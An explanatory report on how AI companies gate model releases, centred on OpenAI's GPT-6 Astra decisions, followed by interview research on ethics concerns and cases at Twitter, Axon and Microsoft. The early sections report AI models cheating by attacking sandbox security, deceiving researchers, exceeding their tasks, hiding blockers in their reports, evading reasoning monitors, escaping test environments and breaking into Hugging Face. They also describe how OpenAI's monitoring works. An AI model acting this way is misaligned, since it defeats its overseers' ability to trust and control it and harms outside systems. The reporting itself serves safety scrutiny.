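OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials with experts, it built an attack that broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

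By then the company had changed how it developed the model. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and monitored all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

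The model changed too. OpenAI gave both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems rather than solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that the training worked, at least on a fault the company already knew to look for.

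OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that ordinary subscribers were due to follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work. It accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

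This design change is better documented than most because OpenAI announced the warning, the delay and the new safeguards as they happened. But the safeguards standard was still unfinished when Astra reached the test, although the threshold was already defined. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI worked out those safeguards in August, when it already had a model it wanted to sell, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this strictly complied with the rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold.

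### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays the newspaper's account that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

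Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, put it more mildly, telling reporters that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent is more likely to look for a way around a restriction, so that behaviour may have been partly a side effect of the improvement.

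Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two tests, staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. GPT-6 Astra had set a fairly high standard on the first test, as OpenAI had found it much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

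In this case, OpenAI withheld a whole product because of how it behaved in testing, which it had failed to do with GPT-4o. It may have acted differently because the warning in 2026 included scores, or because an agent acting without permission alarms a company more than a flattering chatbot does.

The rule behind the decision is less clear. The framework's capability thresholds are public, but Jain's "bar" concerned behaviour, and outsiders didn't know where it was set. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process alone. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

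### What OpenAI released next

The Associated Press called the September decision a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation. The safety report for OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2, appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. In between, according to its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI published a shorter report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra report.

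The evidence doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1, as it should have if the gate worked as hoped. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, particularly when working as agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section on "blocker deception".

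| Fault | GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra, released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting without permission | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents' behaviour |
| Misreporting its own work | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |

The size of the second fault matters, but the best available figure is second-hand. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack, a technology news site, that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests, but does not make clear which model it was compared with. A doubling could mean a rise from one case in 1,000 to two, or from 20% to 40%.

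OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, and then released another model that did worse than Astra on a similar measure. The company may have applied the same standard to both if GPT-6.1 was far worse than the later model, or if GPT-6.1's two faults together were unacceptable when a milder form of one was not. It may also have lowered its standard. Scores for both models on the same tests would do much to settle the question.

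Even if GPT-6.2 stays within its permissions better than GPT-6.1 did, the gate may not be the reason. OpenAI had been strengthening this part of its training since the summer and would have built another model anyway. The company may have found a fault in one training run that happened not to recur in the next.

A better test result can also be misleading. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would pass, and might behave differently after release.

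### Why a company stops

Jain attributes the GPT-6.1 decision to the model falling short in testing, but OpenAI had several other reasons to be careful in the summer of 2026.

The most serious incident was in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, as well as 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

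OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results, and the dates it gave help separate their effects. Immediately after the incident, it stopped some of its models from running code or reaching the internet in its research systems. It also paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra. It would probably have taken these measures whatever Astra had scored. After the warning of 7 August, it added monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and stopped work on the model that fell short of the new controls. The test result contributed more than the incident to these later steps and to the restrictions on Astra's release.

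Political pressure may have influenced the September decision, since a company under scrutiny benefits from being seen to hold something back. The news came the day before OpenAI's president was due at the White House for the AI safety meeting that produced the voluntary accord. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also reports that 15 state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

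Skipping an October update also had a lower commercial cost than delaying a flagship model when rivals are ahead. Customers already had new products, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models the week before the cancellation. Still, Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 was expected to be much better at working without human help, which customers pay for.

Politics and timing can't easily explain why OpenAI stopped this model in particular, because it released the two smaller models in the same month, under the same scrutiny and after the same incidents. The smaller models were less capable, which weakens the comparison, but it still suggests that OpenAI chose which model to stop based on the test results. The pressure may have affected how bad a result had to be for OpenAI to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a known reporting fault once the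 White House meeting was over, which is consistent with that explanation, but it may also have done so because the fault was minor.

### Other models held back or restricted

Companies have added safeguards or limited access more often than they have cancelled a model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which included filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. Google took a similar precaution with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that August, after the model reached an early-warning level in tests related to such weapons.

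These decisions followed the same reasoning as OpenAI's on Astra. When tests can't show that a model is below the threshold, the company treats it as above. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain tests, and it makes the restrictions harder to avoid by argument alone. But a company can also switch on safeguards without anyone knowing whether they prevented harm, because the model may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

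Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. MacRumors (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple, because the model could also exploit flaws. The restriction limits who can use the model but doesn't change what it can do. How much the restriction helps depends on how quickly those companies repair their software and how soon someone else releases a comparable model to everyone.

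A delay can also end with a release that needs no new safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that make it work. It was the second delay that summer, and Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The extra caution made sense because OpenAI couldn't withdraw weights that people had already copied, as it had done with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI then trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, found that they stayed below its High level, and released the model in August.

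### Rules that companies rewrite

A company can change its own rules for blocking a release. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could block a release, and said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and its guidelines for how models behave. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Less than two weeks after the revision, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old rule probably wouldn't have blocked that version, because the rule concerned models that could change people's beliefs on a large scale, but the episode showed that a model can influence people harmfully without anyone intending it.

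The same revision introduced the provision that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. The argument for this is that holding back one model achieves little if customers and criminals can get the same capability elsewhere. The drawback is that the least careful company can then influence everyone else's standards.

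Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Even if the change was justified, a company that narrows a rule just before having to meet it gives outsiders less reason to trust its next rule.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped this unilateral commitment, which was central to the policy, in the February 2026 revision. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review of some of them.

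Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if careful developers paused while others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests had been less decisive than it had hoped and often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. And one company might not be able to achieve the strongest security measures in the old policy without government help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone.

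Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said in *TIME*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the change was evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. Painter welcomed the greater openness but worried that danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The main benefit of a fixed threshold is that it provides such a moment. Without one, a developer can accurately report a growing risk every few months without anyone being obliged to act on it.

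Anthropic's argument about rivals is strongest if no other company would stop, and by September 2026 that was less clear. OpenAI had slowed down twice, and *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes the company's view that the industry couldn't responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". In August, OpenAI had also promised to extend its framework to cover training as well as release, so not every revision has weakened the rules.

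### Models that stay inside the company

Safety tests that can stop a release control what customers get. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

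OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Staff doubts aren't test results, and people who work on safety may worry more than their colleagues. But they have seen results that outsiders haven't, and their worry resembles the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o before any measurements supported it.

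The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point, since one of the models involved had never been released. For the test, OpenAI's researchers had switched off the safeguards that its public products used at the time. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

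## What practitioners say decides whether a finding is acted on

An employee who doubts that a product is safe usually has to convince someone else before anything changes. Since 2019, several research teams have asked technology workers what happened after they raised a concern and what affected the outcome.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics across a company. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draw on later conversations with people in similar roles. *Designing Responsible AI* (Wang, Madaio and colleagues, 2023; a different Wang led the Farsight study) focuses on designers in early product work. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports what software engineers said, most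 of whom worked outside the largest technology companies. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) studies product managers, who set a team's priorities and allocate its resources.

| Study | Participants | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people, all at companies with over 1,000 employees | Interviews and fieldwork |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people in 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Interviews in late 2019, then a workshop |
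| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff | Interviews and about 40 hours of observation |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 engineers, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Survey and interviews |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 designers and user researchers and eight responsible AI experts, all at the researchers' own company | Interviews |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 US product managers, and 303 people in product management in several countries | Interviews, then a survey |

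These studies show how decisions look to the people involved, but four of the six concentrate on people who do responsible AI work, mostly at large companies. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia. Selective memory and silence also affect the results, as in any interview study. Ali's team contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. None of the six studies was an experiment, so when an interviewee says that an earlier review would have helped, that is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

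### Timing

Responsible AI staff told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences when a team consulted them while its idea was still forming. But teams often came to them after training a model and just before launching it, when any correction had to be rushed. Late consultation mainly affects the approval step between noticing a harm and shipping a change. Managers accept a smaller share of proposals because each one takes more work to carry out.

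The company that Wang and colleagues studied had placed many of its experts and designers in central teams. They "dropped in" on projects that had already begun, so they found it hard to reverse earlier decisions. One practitioner couldn't get a team to respond to concerns about an idea, and made up newspaper headlines about how it could go wrong. The team dropped the idea. The practitioner thought the headlines had a big effect. The team also lost very little by abandoning the idea at that point.

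One ethics worker thought earlier contact would remove most of the tension with product teams, but also wondered why teams left it so late. Teams that come early may do so partly because they care more, in which case they would have accepted more changes at any stage.

### A named owner

One person told Rakova and colleagues that raising algorithmic fairness at work led straight to the question "Whose job is this?" If nobody can answer, a harm someone has noticed may never lead to a proposed fix. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models heading for release, and their companies created full-time teams only in response to the results. The study doesn't report what happened to the models.

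An owner can also give other teams an excuse not to work on ethics themselves. According to Ali and colleagues, some product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand over all the work, even when only the product team understood the model. Other teams may not know that the owner exists. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

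Frequent reorganisations make ownership harder to keep. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects the company had already tried. If a proposal depends on one manager's goodwill, its backers may have to start again when that manager moves.

Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, so more companies probably have someone responsible for it than in 2019. But Smith and colleagues still found that product managers didn't act because they felt responsibility was shared and unclear.

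### Authority to block

Many owners can only advise. A former engineer and ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The 80% includes any auditor who had this happen at least once, so the share of recommendations that were not implemented could be much lower.

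Rakova and colleagues put the problem to 13 groups at a machine learning conference. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would turn some rejected proposals into accepted ones, but one person's misjudgement could also stop a harmless product. The participants were already interested in responsible AI and were considering a hypothetical company.

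Some of the experts in Wang and colleagues' study had the power to block a release, but even they found it hard to work against a culture of moving fast. They mostly advised teams that had asked for help. One expert said the company could try to impose change, but it was better if the team wanted it. Designers had less power and tried not to look like "blockers".

Engineers and ethics staff in the earlier studies saw product managers as the people who decide. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' study instead saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers". If their account is accurate, product managers have less authority than the engineers and ethics staff believed. But a manager who once turned down an ethics proposal has some reason to remember having had no choice. Either way, a proposal can stall when an engineer thinks the product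 manager decides and the product manager thinks the executives do.

### How companies measure and promote staff

Many technology companies choose one main figure, such as monthly users or revenue, as their "North Star" metric and judge staff by how much they add to it. Suppose the supermarket rates its product manager on how many customers finish signing up for the meal assistant. If a question about allergies makes 2% of them give up, that loss appears in the next weekly report, but an allergic reaction that the question prevents is never recorded. The manager can agree that the harm is real and still have a reason to refuse to add the question.

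An intern at a large company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that their team had to show that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than limiting it would. This required firm evidence linking the platform to harm in the outside world, and the intern never saw any that was strong enough. The company didn't require similar proof that the product was harmless, so without the evidence nothing changed.

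One possible remedy is to measure ethics too. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people discussed how to include such a measure in annual staff reviews. One ethics worker in Ali's study had been told early on that a North Star metric for fairness "would have just changed everything". But a metric needs a target, and when engineers who tried fairness software asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, there was often no clear answer. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than having none. Interviewees in product teams often had to reduce their work to clicks and customer numbers, which may be unrelated to harm.

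### Time and budget

A manager can accept that a problem exists and still reject the solution. One engineer told Widder and colleagues about an app for checking that workers on a site followed the rules. The engineer's manager wanted it to show where they were at all times, although most would install it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the fix was too much work and wouldn't approve it.

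The engineer noticed a harm, proposed a specific change and won the argument, but the change was still not accepted. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. The engineer believed the client did so because a resignation makes a consulting firm look unable to manage its work, a reason unrelated to privacy.

A tight budget can also help. A machine learning researcher worried that a project on facial identification, which finds out who is in a picture, would lead to surveillance and bias, and told managers that the team was too short-staffed to do it. The project switched to facial verification, an easier task that checks whether two pictures show the same person, because it was cheaper as well as safer. None of the published accounts of red-teaming contained a change like this to a product's basic concept.

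Smith and colleagues found a similar division by cost. Product managers could hold reviews within their teams and protect private data without special support, but audits, adversarial testing and delayed launches needed incentives from the organisation. Committed leaders and company principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely.

That figure probably compares odds, since the researchers used logistic regression, where results are usually given as odds ratios. If 20% of managers without committed leaders carried out a practice, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Fourteen times those odds is 3.5, which corresponds to 78% of managers, or about four times the share. That would still be a large difference, but the survey can't show that leadership caused it. Companies with committed leaders may also have more money, and managers who already do this work may be more likely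 to describe their leaders as supportive.

### Personal risk

Fear stops proposals before anyone with authority hears them. Another engineer in Widder and colleagues' study had to write software that rounded a property's coordinates before checking whether it qualified for insurance. Rounding could put a house in the wrong place and leave its owner without cover. The engineer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, suggested a third answer besides yes and no, for properties on the boundary that needed another look. The client didn't care. The engineer quit after their manager objected to them speaking out of turn and threatened to fire them.

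An engineer's willingness to lose the job can also put pressure on management. An engineer working on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update that might endanger patients and told the manager to issue a written warning or a dismissal. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Engineers with savings, no dependants or scarce skills can take this risk more easily than someone whose visa depends on the job, so the concerns a company hears depend partly on its employees' circumstances. Ethics staff from marginalised groups told Ali and colleagues that they felt more pressure to speak up and were more at risk when they did.

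A newer survey suggests that developers face this problem too, not only ethics specialists. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a study from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which drew on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as one for watching citizens. The researchers noted that refusing could be "career-limiting". But the question was hypothetical and broad, and some respondents may have had a justified security measure in mind, so fear for their careers may not explain all of the 74%.

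### Customers, press and law

Most of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues heard about acted only under outside pressure, above all the prospect of catastrophic press coverage. Some staff made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The made-up headlines in Wang's study probably also worked by making bad publicity seem real before it happened.

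Outside pressure makes managers more willing to accept a proposal and pay for it. Several high-profile crane accidents had made everyone nervous when an engineer reported an apparent fault in simulations of construction cranes, and the company investigated thoroughly and traced it to a data entry error. But when another engineer suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand and offering more skin colours, as a well-known competitor did, the engineer was told that nobody had asked for it.

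Customers, who are often not the people a system harms, can also resist a fix, as the insurance client did. Contractors told Widder and colleagues that they depended on clients for future work and felt they had to do what those clients wanted.

Pressure from the press can also keep companies from noticing everyday harms. Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies copy one another's responses to public scandals and so develop the same blind spots. Laws could cover more of these harms, and the people Ali's team interviewed agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines. But some feared that uniform rules could make things worse, for example by requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

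### Skills or power

Researchers disagree about which obstacle matters most. People who build tools for finding harms tend to assume that developers lack knowledge, methods or practice. Widder and colleagues argue that developers can often see the problem but lack the power to fix it. They want research and teaching to help workers gain that power, both individually and collectively. Metcalf and colleagues add that a checklist or software package may create an "illusion of completion", leading a company to consider its ethical work finished.

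The two views predict different things.

| Question | If skills are the obstacle | If power is the obstacle | What participants reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose concerns get a response? | Those of people who understand the harm best | Those of people who are senior or hard to replace | Several told Rakova and colleagues that their seniority got them heard |
| Which fixes fail? | Technically difficult ones | Ones that cost money or annoy a client | Widder and colleagues describe a client rejecting a simple third answer |
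| What gets a company to act? | Better tools and training | Pressure from outside or above | Mostly press and legal pressure, according to Rakova and colleagues |
| What can staff do without support? | Most things, once trained | Only cheap things | Smith and colleagues found reviews but not audits or delays |

The power view does better on all four questions. It also fits Widder's study, in which concerns became harder to resolve the more they challenged the employer. Companies were often willing to fix a bug, less willing to change a feature they had asked for, and least willing to question their whole business. An engineer at a payday lender said raising the real concern would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

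However, the way researchers chose their participants favours this result. Widder's survey asked engineers about ethical concerns they had already had, and most of the other studies recruited people who work on responsible AI. Someone who had never noticed a harm would have had little to say, so the studies would make noticing harms look easy even if most developers were bad at it.

One director told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced and that there had been no need to consult the fairness team. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A better tool might have shown the director the problem, but the director may have had good reasons not to look. Deng and colleagues find that practitioners still lack training and expertise as well as organisational support, so neither side can use the newer evidence to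 dismiss the other.

The dispute is also partly about which skills matter. The researcher who moved a project away from facial identification gained no new authority but knew which argument would persuade the managers. Widder's team recommends teaching engineers to negotiate this way, though it works only when the safer product also suits the company.

A company could test the two views by randomly giving some teams a better tool for finding harms, some the right to delay a launch by two weeks to fix what they find, some both, and some neither. If the main obstacle is a lack of skill, the tool alone should lead to more shipped fixes. If it is a lack of power, the right to delay should lead to more fixes than the tool does, and the tool should help mainly the teams that also have that right.

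## Company cases in which findings changed the product or were overruled

No company appears to have run that experiment. But in a few cases, outsiders can see both what someone found and what the company did about it. Twitter and Axon, a maker of police equipment, each gave up a use of AI that people had criticised. Axon later overruled its own advisers, Microsoft left out safeguards that its staff had proposed, and Meta replaced many of its human reviews with software.

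### Twitter stops cropping most photos

In 2018, Twitter began using a machine learning model to crop photos in users' timelines. The model had learned from recordings of where people look in pictures. It gave each part of a photo a "saliency" score, an estimate of how likely it was to catch the eye, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the software kept a white person's face and cut out a Black person's.

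Twitter had tested for this before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces from different groups in one image, noted which face the model preferred, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But 200 trials can easily miss a moderate bias. A model with no preference would choose each group about half the time, and 95% of such tests would land within this distance of 50%:

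1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 7 percentage points

A model that chose the white face 54% of the time would therefore pass about four tests in five.

Three of the company's researchers later found that rate. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) used photos of celebrities and ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. The model favoured white people over Black people by 54% to 46%, and women over men by 58% to 42%. The earlier test used different photos, so its small size may not be the only reason it found nothing.

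Users had also complained that the software cropped photos to show women's bodies. The researchers found that it missed the head in only about three photos in 100, for men and women alike, usually because it had picked something like the number on a sports shirt.

Part of the problem was that the software always cropped around the single highest-scoring point. If two people in a photo scored almost the same, the preview left out the one with the slightly lower score every time anyone posted the photo. Yee and colleagues considered less drastic fixes, such as choosing at random among the high-scoring points, but recommended dropping the model. Even if it treated every group equally, it would still determine how people appeared in their own posts, without accounting for what the picture meant to them.

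In May 2021, Twitter's phone apps began showing photos of standard proportions in full and giving users an accurate preview before they posted. The company explained in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

This change very probably reduced the harm, because software can't cut anyone out of a photo that it doesn't crop. But the study can't have started Twitter's move away from automatic cropping. Twitter promised on 1 October 2020 to rely less on it, and the researchers collected their photos that November. Public complaints came first, as they did when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. The study may still have influenced Twitter's decision to remove the model instead of training a fairer one.

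Twitter also admitted that it should have anticipated the harm when it designed the feature. Two of the three researchers worked on the company's machine learning ethics team. Twitter laid off most of that team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

### Axon keeps face recognition off its cameras

Axon sells Tasers and is the largest supplier of police body cameras. In 2018, it set up a board of outside experts to advise it on AI, but the board could not approve or block products. NPR (2018) reported that face recognition could help Axon sell software subscriptions to police forces. In April 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to the board, urging it to prevent real-time face recognition on body cameras, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy organisation that signed the letter. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join the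 board declined.

In its *First Report* (2019), the Axon AI Ethics Board considered three hypothetical uses of face recognition on body cameras: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. The board concluded that the technology produced too many false matches, missed too many real ones, and worked less well on women, young people and people of colour. It recommended that Axon commit to not developing products that match faces to a database.

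Axon agreed the same day, according to *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products* by the Policing Project, a New York University centre that provided the board's staff.

The board had the advantage of advising Axon early. Axon told the members that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, so the company gave up possible revenue but no finished work. The members wrote that they wanted to suggest changes before they became "cost-prohibitive", and that their advice appeared to have changed Axon's direction. However, camera batteries at the time couldn't power continuous face scanning through a whole shift, so Axon might not have been able to sell a useful product soon.

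The promise was also limited to the present. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", in a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

### An armed drone, and face recognition again

The same board spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to mount a Taser on a drone or robot. In May 2022, it voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. According to the Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*, the majority had considered the safeguards Axon was willing to add but still worried that police might use force more often and would use the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups.

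On 2 June, shortly after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drone anyway, for schools and other places where mass shootings might happen. It also planned to surround these places with live-streaming cameras. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* points out that the board had never evaluated the drone for this purpose. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which can prevent a catastrophe or at least limit it.

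Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Axon said its announcement "was intended to initiate a conversation", according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The public resignations stopped the drone, at least for a time, after the board's vote had failed to do so. This kind of pressure is hard to repeat, because members who resign can't advise on the next product. Axon bought a military drone maker in 2023, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), but the purchase alone doesn't show that Axon restarted Project ION.

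In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces, with up to 50 officers taking part, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The cameras checked faces against a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people. The list resembles the most-wanted list that the board had considered in 2019.

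Axon said in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition* that it wanted to learn from trials outside the United States, in places where police use of the technology was already growing. It said it was taking advice from a newer ethics council and that the benefits would have to outweigh the costs and risks. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

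Axon didn't necessarily break its promise, since the board had said it would reconsider face recognition on body cameras if the technology became much more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. But the board's members also wanted an open, democratic process before any police force adopted it, and the Edmonton trial fell short of that. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the afternoon they unveiled the trial, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The commissioner's office said the trial might end before the office finished its review. The police argued that they didn't legally need the commissioner's feedback for a trial, but the commissioner disagreed.

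Axon's 2019 decision held for about six years and may have spared some people a false match by an unreliable system. But by 2025, most of the people who had argued for it were no longer advising the company.

### Microsoft's memo about copying artists

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product teams turn the company's AI principles into designs. It also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game for imagining how a product could cause harm. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes what happened when the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions.

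In a 2022 memo, the team reported that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could hurt artists financially and bring Microsoft bad publicity. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name.

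Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts may be true, because Microsoft could have rejected the two proposals and changed something else. In the reply as Platformer reports it, Microsoft doesn't say what it changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the change made copying any harder.

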